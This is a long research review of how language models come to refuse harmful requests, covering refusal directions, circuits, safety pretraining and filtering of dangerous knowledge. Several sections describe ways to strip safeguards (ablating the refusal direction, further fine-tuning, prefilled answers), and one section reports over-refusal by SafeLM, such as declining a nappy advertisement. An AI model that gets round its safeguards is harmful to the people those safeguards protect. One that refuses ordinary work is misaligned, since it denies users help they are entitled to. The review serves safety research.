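The vector r is μ − ν, where μ is the mean activation on harmful requests and ν is the mean on harmless ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the means were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then r would be (2, 0), because the means differ only in the first number. The researchers computed a candidate r for each layer and each token position after the request. For each of 13 chat models, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

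Adding r to a chat model's activations on a harmless request moves them towards the average for harmful requests, and this made chat models refuse harmless requests. For example, the chat version of Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation x points along the direction:

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

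It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The name "refusal direction" can be misleading, because the direction is computed by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, regardless of which requests the model refuses. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests, so grouping requests by harmfulness is almost the same as grouping them by refusal. This isn't true of base models, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model may have little to do with refusal.

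### The direction in base models

In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers compared the directions from four chat models with the activations of the corresponding base models. The cosine similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the representation already exists in the base model and that post-training repurposes it for refusal. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhou and others as further evidence that base models encode whether a request is harmful.

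This is good evidence that base models distinguish the two sets of requests, but the sets differ in more than harmfulness. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca's everyday instructions. A network that represented only whether a text was about crime or weapons would produce a similar result, and a model has to represent a text's subject to predict it well.

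Post-training also changes the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* computed one refusal direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and another from its post-trained version, and found that they differed, while a direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed very similar. Nguyen and colleagues found that all three of their training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B. These results are compatible with the appendix, because a base model's activations can separate harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's direction even if they differ more along another direction.

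Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that models learn concepts of harm during pretraining, because activity in the first layer affected refusal in almost all of their models. But they tested the post-trained versions, so this is indirect evidence about base models.

### Steering base models towards refusal

Cosine similarity is a correlation, so it can't show that the direction affects what a base model writes. The researchers who had counted refusals in Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 tested this by steering (changing a model's activations while it runs). They used 32 pairs of requests to compute one direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then added each direction to the base model's activations.

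Steering raised the share of harmful requests the base models refused from about half to more than 88 percent. Directions from the base and chat versions both worked, and the resulting refusals usually differed only slightly. The base networks must therefore contain something that turns these directions into written refusals. Since these models had no post-training, they learned it by predicting text.

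Steering also made the base models refuse harmless requests, so it shows that moving the activations in this direction leads to refusal, but not that they normally move that way because the model has recognised harm. Together with the appendix, the results suggest that Qwen and Gemma refuse only some harmful requests because such requests move the activations in this direction, but often not far enough to produce a refusal. Neither experiment tested this directly, for example by checking whether the requests a base model refuses move the activations further in this direction than those it answers.

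Steering also raised LLaMA 1's refusal rate, but with the direction taken from LLaMA 1 itself, the refusals were often statements that it did not understand the request. Directions transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna. The researchers suggest that post-training may have changed the refusal mechanism more in this older model.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that a refusal direction from a post-trained model was effective in its base version, but a base model's direction had little effect in the post-trained one. The study included Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The finding complicates the claim that post-training only strengthens a mechanism already present in the base model. Post-training may strengthen that mechanism and also add parts that the base model's direction doesn't capture.

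### Refusal circuits

Yu and colleagues searched base models for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals on its own. They kept the model's weights fixed and used 100 harmful requests to learn which neurons to include. They searched only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, unchanged.

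The circuits found in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B each contained less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. In a test on BeaverTails, the intact models refused 16 to 48 percent of the harmful requests. With the MLP neurons outside the circuit switched off, every model refused all of them. Mistral may again have been the instruction-tuned version.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the test included no harmless requests. The search also rewarded refusals, so it may have assembled a circuit that refuses from neurons that don't normally work together. Independent searches of the same model found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit), which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 41 percent of their neurons. Yu and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly, so none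 of these circuits is the model's only refusal mechanism.

Across the two groups' experiments, interfering with the direction or the circuit nearly stopped all the models from refusing except LLaMA 1. But in Qwen 2.5, interfering with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons also lowered the refusal rate, from 61 to 23 percent, so some of the effect attributed to its circuit may come from general damage to the network.

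Yu and colleagues then tested whether safety training can build on the circuits. They trained models to refuse by changing only the neurons in the circuits, and compared this with training an equal number of random neurons.

| Model | HarmBench harmful-response rate before training | After training the circuit | After training random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% |
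| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.0% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

The figures after training are averages over four runs. Training the circuits worked clearly better than training random neurons, which suggests that the search found something relevant to refusal. But training random neurons also reduced the harmful-response rate considerably, so training can produce refusals even when the neurons aren't carefully chosen.

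When Llama 3 8B learned to imitate refusals through its circuit, its compliance rate on HarmBench fell to 5.7 percent in the main run, but on XSTest's less obvious harmful requests it fell only from 64.5 to 62.0 percent. The training seems to have connected refusal to openly harmful wording and little else. A base model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests may likewise depend more on how a request sounds than on what someone could do with the answer.

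Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a model refuses harmless requests. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate safe responses, it refused 59.6 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 6.0 percent. It still gave harmful responses to 34.3 percent of a set of harmful requests, most of them disguised, down from 65.5 percent. If the base model could already reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones and only had to learn to refuse the harmful ones, this training should have caused fewer mistaken refusals.

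### What a refusal opening changes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much of a refusal a base model can produce once the refusal has been started for it. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, along with the first few words of each response. GPT-4 then judged whether the completed responses were harmful.

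| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base, harmful | Gemma 7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

Even the least effective openings cut the rate to about a quarter of its original level in Llama and a sixth in Gemma. The most effective one cut the base models' rate to 0 percent for Llama and 2.1 percent for Gemma, about the same as the chat versions without help. The mixture-of-sources account predicts this effect.

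Post-training could therefore make a model look much safer by changing little more than how its responses begin. Qi and colleagues argue that developers' methods largely do this. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 percent of its responses to the harmful requests they tested with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The probabilities that chat and base models assigned to each token of a harmful answer also differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

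The opening words are only part of the explanation. When the response began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", Llama 2's base version still gave harmful responses about 15 percent of the time, while its chat version gave none. Post-training must also have changed what the model writes after those words, even if only by making the next few words complete the refusal.

The experiment shows that these base models had already learned how refusals continue but usually failed to start one. It provides little evidence about whether they recognise harm, because the researchers supplied the opening words, "I cannot fulfill". A base model might continue those words with a refusal after a harmless request too, and the table includes no harmless requests for comparison. An off-topic response would also count as not harmful.

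### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The strongest evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing comes from chat models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, but no base models. It compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the response.

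They used the models' mistakes to separate the two signals. Some harmful requests got answers and some harmless ones got refusals, so for these cases harmfulness and refusal point to different groups. For each activation h, the researchers computed

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where μ₁ is the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused and μ₂ is the mean for harmless requests that it answered. A positive score places the activation closer to the refused harmful requests. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly had positive scores, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. By the end of the formatting, most of those scores were negative, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

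Steering experiments supported this separation. Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model would normally answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to an affirmative one, while steering along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". This difference would be hard to explain if the two directions represented the same thing.

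The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. If base models are similar, they might detect a chemical weapons request and a hacking request in different ways, even though the resulting refusals look the same. Further training that made the chat models accept harmful requests had little effect on their harmfulness signal, so a model can evidently keep the signal while it complies.

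This distinction makes the earlier evidence from base models ambiguous. The 2024 appendix measured them at a line break after the request, using a direction that could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. The high similarity may mean that the base models represented the harm, or that they had some tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' test would suit base models well, because many of them answer some harmful requests and refuse others without any intervention.

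### Weights that support harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models use to write harmful answers. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful responses, then zeroed the weights that mattered for those responses but not for ordinary tasks. In chat models, zeroing between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of the weights greatly reduced harmful responses, even when the model couldn't refuse. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is between 40,000 and 80,000 weights.

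Removing the weights identified as supporting malware writing also made the models produce less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The altered models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, which suggests that understanding harm and producing it depend on partly different weights. The five categories of harm in the test included malware but not chemical weapons, so removing these weights might not reduce instructions for chemical weapons.

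Orgad and colleagues tested base models, including the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They found it harder to reduce harmful answers in these models without also damaging their ability to answer trivia questions. They also followed OLMo 3 7B through its training and found that harmful answering gradually became separable from other abilities. They could impair harmful answering by more than an increase in refusals would explain only after a stage in which the model learned to prefer better responses to worse ones.

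Base models therefore seem to answer harmful requests with much of the same machinery as harmless ones. This fits the idea that they follow the intent of any request that resembles a question with an answer. It also means that the mechanism shared across harm types was found mostly in chat models. Qwen's base model was a partial exception. It separated harmful from harmless requests more than Llama's did, but it already refused some requests. The researchers suspect that it had some alignment training, and they found that refusal and separability were strongly correlated across models.

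### Small models and uncertain training data

The base models in the steering, circuit and refusal-opening experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Orgad and colleagues found that separation became stronger in larger models, so small base models may be a poor guide to how large ones are organised internally.

The training data is a more serious problem for explaining where the refusal mechanism came from. Steering and removal gave the clearest results in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, and the least clear in LLaMA 1, the only one of the three whose web text predates ChatGPT. The newer models may therefore have learned the shared mechanism from earlier assistants' refusals rather than from human writing about harm. But LLaMA 1 was also less capable, which could explain its less clear results, and one older model isn't enough to tell which explanation is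 right.

Pythia would be a better test because its training data is older and public. Researchers could compare its activations on harmful requests it answers, harmful requests it refuses, and harmless requests that use the same vocabulary. If Pythia fails to detect harm in the requests it answers, its activations on them should resemble those on the harmless requests. If it detects harm without refusing, its activations on the harmful requests it answers should resemble those on the refused ones at the end of the request, and diverge only just before the response.

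## Pretraining experiments: what happens when the text is changed

Published base models such as Qwen 3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B differ in architecture, length of training and many undisclosed choices as well as in training text, so comparing their refusal rates can't show what the text alone did. A stronger test is to train two models from scratch in the same way, changing only the text. Any difference in their behavior before post-training then comes from the text, apart from random variation between training runs. Such experiments are expensive, so the models are small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters where the researchers report a size.

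Korbak and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored training text by how well it matched human preferences and taught the model to associate each grade of text with a marker, so that starting a prompt with the marker for good text would steer the model towards good continuations. According to *Safety Pretraining*, models of around 100 million parameters trained this way were less toxic than fine-tuned ones. But Chen, Tucker and colleagues object in the Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) that such a model still learns what the bad text contains, so someone may be able to extract it. Researchers have since tried both to change how models tend to respond to harmful requests and to remove the knowledge needed to answer them.

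### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

*Safety Pretraining* describes SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The developers used two classifiers to score documents from 0 (suitable for anyone) to 5 (highly unsafe) and kept the higher score for each. They then used the unsafe documents to create new training text.

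Llama 3.1 8B rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations between a parent and a child, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject was sensitive. The refusal dialogues in RefuseWeb drew on documents with scores of 4 or 5. The developers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" in these dialogues with various names and jobs, so the dialogues showed many kinds of people declining requests. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B then turned the dialogues into articles like those on educational websites. The developers call these articles moral education.

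They also scattered a special marker through the unsafe text, at 5 percent of positions, but not the safe text. When the finished model generates text, an optional procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to produce the marker next.

The instructions for writing RefuseWeb list malware and hacking among the kinds of requests to refuse, but not chemical weapons, which would have to come under physical harm.

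### Testing the model before any tuning

The developers built JB-Completions, the completion test for base models, by rewriting harmful requests from existing collections as the beginnings of texts. HarmBench's judge classifies each continuation as harmful or not. A standard base model gave harmful continuations 44 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the safety-pretrained model.

Neither model had post-training, so refusal training can't explain the difference. The odds of a harmful continuation fell by a factor of about 6.4, from 44:56 to 11:89. On the mixture account, we would expect this drop if the new text increased the weight of harmless sources relative to harmful ones about sixfold.

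A model trained on many moral-education articles might continue a dangerous prompt with a warning about the subject, which counts as safe even though it contains no refusal. *Safety Pretraining* also gives a single rate for the whole test, so the improvement could be larger for hacking than for chemical weapons, or the reverse.

The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through safety training, wrote some of the new text. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining text can make a base model much safer, but it doesn't show that ordinary human writing would have the same effect.

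### Which changes mattered, and what survived

The developers measured the effect of each ingredient only after further training. They first taught each version to follow instructions, using examples that included some refusals, and this brought every version's harmful-response rate close to zero. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and this weakened the refusals more in some versions than in others.

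| Pretraining text | Harmful-response rate after safety tuning and then mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| As above, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| As above, with moral education | 20.0% |
| As above, with markers in unsafe text | About 8% |

These figures suggest that what a model learns in pretraining can persist through later training, but they don't show how much each ingredient contributed to the base model's fall from 44 to 11 percent. The timing of the markers also mattered, since adding them only during instruction tuning left a rate of about 30 percent.

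Moral education produced the smallest reduction in the table, 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and about 12 for the markers, although *Safety Pretraining* credits it with the largest gain. The order of the interventions may have hidden part of moral education's effect, because the developers made its articles from refusal dialogues that the model had already seen.

The most surprising result is that training only on the safest documents made the model worse. The paper attributes this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe material when its training data contains none. The mixture account suggests a similar explanation. Warnings and refusals mostly appear in documents about dangerous subjects, so filtering out those documents also removes examples of people declining to help. However, the rise is only 5 points and might not recur if someone retrained the models.

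### A model that checks its own text

*Safety Pretraining* changed what the training text says about harm. In June 2026, *Beyond Safe Data* reported an experiment that kept the original text and added safety labels throughout. The researchers split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one as safe or unsafe, with the kind of harm. They inserted each label directly after its segment, and if the segment was unsafe, they also inserted an end-of-document signal so the model would learn to stop there.

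Researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested them on JB-Completions before any tuning. The harmful-response rate was 9.89 percent for the ordinary model, 2.92 percent for the one trained with labels, and 1.01 percent for a version whose labels came with a short hint connecting one segment to the next. If each rate is a simple share of responses, these percentages are possible only with at least 789 responses, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

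A model trained in this way can avoid a harmful response without refusing. It can begin to answer, label its own text as unsafe and stop. In two examples from the tuned version, it wrote a few words or half a sentence before stopping. The result is harmless if the label comes early enough, but a refusal rate wouldn't include it.

### Why one baseline is so much lower

The two ordinary base models had the same number of parameters and closely related designs, and they were given the same test, yet one had a harmful-response rate of 44 percent and the other 9.89 percent. The ordinary model in the later study had a slightly lower rate than the safety-pretrained model in the earlier one.

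Several differences could explain this. The later baseline learned only from educational web pages, which its developers describe as already filtered for quality and safety. The earlier one also learned from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. If the mixture account is right, such text should make a model more likely to answer. SafeLM also trained on about six times as many tokens as the later models, and if its unfiltered counterpart did too, that model may have written more coherent harmful text. HarmBench's judge doesn't count vague attempts, so a weaker model can look safer.

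The judges and maximum response lengths may also have differed. *Beyond Safe Data* used GPT-5.4-mini to judge its tuned models and told it to count even vague or partial answers. If it used the same judge for the base models, that should have raised their rates, which would make the gap harder to explain.

The figures of 11, 2.92 and 1.01 percent can't be used to rank the methods until someone tests both sets of models under the same conditions. Comparisons within each study are safer. In those comparisons, the odds of harm fell by a factor of 6.4 with the SafeLM recipe, 3.6 with labels, and 10.8 with labels and hints.

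### When the benefit disappears

The labels provided little benefit after ordinary post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* tested tuned models by starting a harmful answer for them and checking whether they continued it.

| Where the model learned to label text | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% |
| Both | 7.47% |

Labels in pretraining alone cut the base model's rate by more than two thirds, but they made no useful difference after post-training. The researchers attributed this to the large difference between pretraining and post-training text. Pretraining labels helped only when the developer also used labels in post-training, and then they more than halved the remaining rate.

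Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further without the developer's precautions. Without those precautions, harmless training raised the fully labelled model's rate from 0 to 20.75 percent, and harmful training raised it from 7 to 79.5 percent. The method is therefore better suited to a model that stays on its developer's servers than to a published base model.

### Refusing harmless requests

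*Beyond Safe Data* reports "severe overrefusal on benign requests" by SafeLM. Besides the request about a Shakespearean trip to Japan, SafeLM declined to help with an advertisement for nappies because it wouldn't promote children's products. SafeLM responded helpfully to 88.66 percent of 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.67 percent for the ordinary baseline and 96.00 percent for the model trained with labels.

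SafeLM failed to help with 34 requests, the baseline with 19 and the labelled model with 12. SafeLM's 15 extra failures over the baseline are a little more than two standard errors, so it probably is less helpful, but "severe" seems too strong. In a stricter test, SafeLM also satisfied 13.12 percent of the instructions, against 27.36 percent for the baseline. The paper again attributes this to over-refusal, but the models had different instruction data, which could easily affect how well they follow instructions. When another model compared the quality of their answers with a fixed set of references, SafeLM won 38 percent of the comparisons and the baseline 23.33 percent.

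*Safety Pretraining*, by SafeLM's developers, reports a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal in its introduction, but its evaluation section reports no such loss on 300 harmless requests chosen because they sound harmful. Both could be right if SafeLM handles alarming words well but sometimes sees a problem in an ordinary request where there is none.

Errors in the safety scores may have contributed. One small model the developers tried gave an article about robotic sunglasses a score of 4, claiming that it suggested self-harm and radiation exposure. The developers chose better classifiers for the actual scoring, but they always kept the higher of two scores, which makes false alarms more likely. The pipeline could turn a harmless document with a high score into a dialogue that teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

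All these over-refusal figures come from tuned models. Neither study reports how often the base models declined harmless requests, so the low rates on JB-Completions might partly reflect a general tendency to decline requests.

### Text about how AI systems behave

None of this text was mainly about AI. The persona selection model predicts that the way the training text portrays AI systems should also matter.

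Tice and colleagues tested how changing the pretraining text affects a model's alignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). According to co-author O'Brien's summary on LessWrong, pretraining on text about misaligned AI systems made models less aligned, and synthetic text about well-behaved ones made them more aligned. The differences persisted through post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* calls the reduction in misaligned actions substantial.

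The experiment measured the choices a model makes when it acts as an AI system, not whether it helps a person who wants to misuse it. A model could make good choices in that role and still help with misuse. For example, a story about a loyal AI system might teach a model not to deceive its operator, but also to do whatever the operator asks, including something criminal. If the stories also showed AI systems declining dangerous requests, they would work more like RefuseWeb. The result supports the idea that base models learn characters from descriptions of them, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would refuse chemical weapons or cybercrime requests.

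### Removing knowledge about biological threats

Another approach tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model rather than change how it responds. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same design as Pythia and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some. A language model compiled a list of specialist terms, and the strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version restored flagged documents in the last stage of training if a classifier rated them harmless.

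The researchers used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Other language models could answer about a third of the questions from the options alone, and always picking the longest option would score 46 percent. The researchers therefore reported results on the harder questions separately.

| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
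|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| Remaining questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above chance, and the filtered models scored 9.7 and 8.9 points above. By this measure, filtering removed about half the knowledge. In a version of the test that showed the model one answer at a time, so it couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Other abilities barely changed. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, the model with the weaker filter scored 44.74 percent, compared with 45.70 percent for the unfiltered model.

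The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. This is more than ten times as much training as existing post-training safeguards had withstood. By comparison, circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly lost its effect even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and suggest that good training data on a dangerous subject may be harder to obtain than computing power.

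Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood further training combined with supplied text. They note that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

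The researchers also tried adding false information to the training text so that the model would learn it instead of the facts. This didn't work. Training on documents full of errors often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar with the subject's vocabulary and better at guessing.

These tests measured what the models knew, not whether they would help with a harmful request. A base model trained on filtered text would probably still answer such a request, but with more invented details, so its harmful-response rate on HarmBench might not fall.

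### Anthropic's filtering of weapons text

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full text and the other on filtered text, with the same number of examples in each. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the advantage over chance fell by a third:

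(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Results for mathematics were noisier, and scores for harmless chemistry and biology fell most when the filter removed too much text.

The reduction is real, but it is weak evidence about powerful models. Even the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues also did not test how much of the lost knowledge could be restored by further training or by information in the prompt, leaving that for later work.

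Finding the harmful documents was harder than the researchers' early tests suggested. On synthetic documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On real training text, however, the smaller model worked better alone than with Claude double-checking its choices. The combined filter slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge.

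### Why deletion suits facts better than habits

Filtering made models related to SafeLM slightly more willing to help with harmful requests, and it made O'Brien's models less knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the effect of filtering depends on what it is supposed to prevent. A precise scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work it out. A model learns the general tendency to help from millions of harmless questions and answers, so it keeps that tendency when the harmful ones are removed.

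They tested this on two instruction-tuned models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which was trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to push into harmful responses by further training, and considerably easier to push with a prompt containing examples of compliance. The results fit the proposal, but the models had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the filtered one doesn't seem to have been trained with the full SafeLM recipe. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on deletion to change a model's habits, but not against adding refusals.

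A base model with more refusals in its training text would decline chemical weapons requests more often, but might give an accurate answer when it failed to decline. If the dangerous chemistry were removed from the training text instead, the model would still answer, but with less usable information. A developer could combine the two approaches.

### Could filtering work for cybercrime?

Neither O'Brien's team nor Anthropic's tried to remove knowledge about computer crime. Anthropic's filter left the model's coding ability intact, but it targeted text about weapons, which has little to do with programming. A cybercrime filter would have to distinguish ordinary programming text from cybercrime text that resembles it much more closely.

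Suppose a hypothetical set of a million programming documents contains 1,000 that would help a criminal. A classifier that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would remove 950 harmful documents and 19,980 harmless ones. If the overlap with ordinary security work caused it to wrongly flag 10 percent instead, it would remove 99,900 harmless documents along with the same 950 harmful ones.

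Even a perfect filter might fail, because a model can put dangerous knowledge together from harmless pieces. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Some texts named a drug and gave its effect, as a list of side effects does, while others named an effect and gave a drug that produces it. Only texts that gave a drug for a harmful effect counted as dangerous. The researchers removed all of these and trained small models to refuse questions asking for such drugs, but two kinds of attack still drew correct harmful answers 30.6 and 43.2 percent of the time. The models had learned from the side effects which drugs cause harm, and could use that knowledge in reverse. Removing the harmful side effects too brought both rates close to zero, but lowered the score on legitimate questions from 73.46 to 53.89 percent.

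Filtering has much the same problem in computer security. People publish descriptions of software flaws so that others can fix them, but an attacker can find a flaw from any description detailed enough to fix it. Deleting only the instructions for attacks would leave these descriptions in the training text, and deleting the descriptions too would make the model worse at defending computers. A model that programs well may also be able to work from documentation in its prompt, which filtering the training text doesn't remove.

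More precise filters could reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Removing medical tokens from the training text of 1.8-billion-parameter models caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine, meaning that a filtered model needs roughly 7,000 times as much training compute to do equally well. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging. The method may work less well for cybercrime, though. Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, while a program written to break into a computer may use the same commands as one written to maintain it.

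Filtering therefore looks more promising for chemical weapons than for cybercrime, although some chemistry knowledge is also general enough to remain after filtering. Filtering might still work for narrow factual material about cybercrime, such as the code of known malicious programs. But it is unlikely to remove the general programming skill that many cybercrime requests depend on, so a developer would have to change how the model responds to those requests, which is the aim of RefuseWeb's dialogues about malware and hacking.
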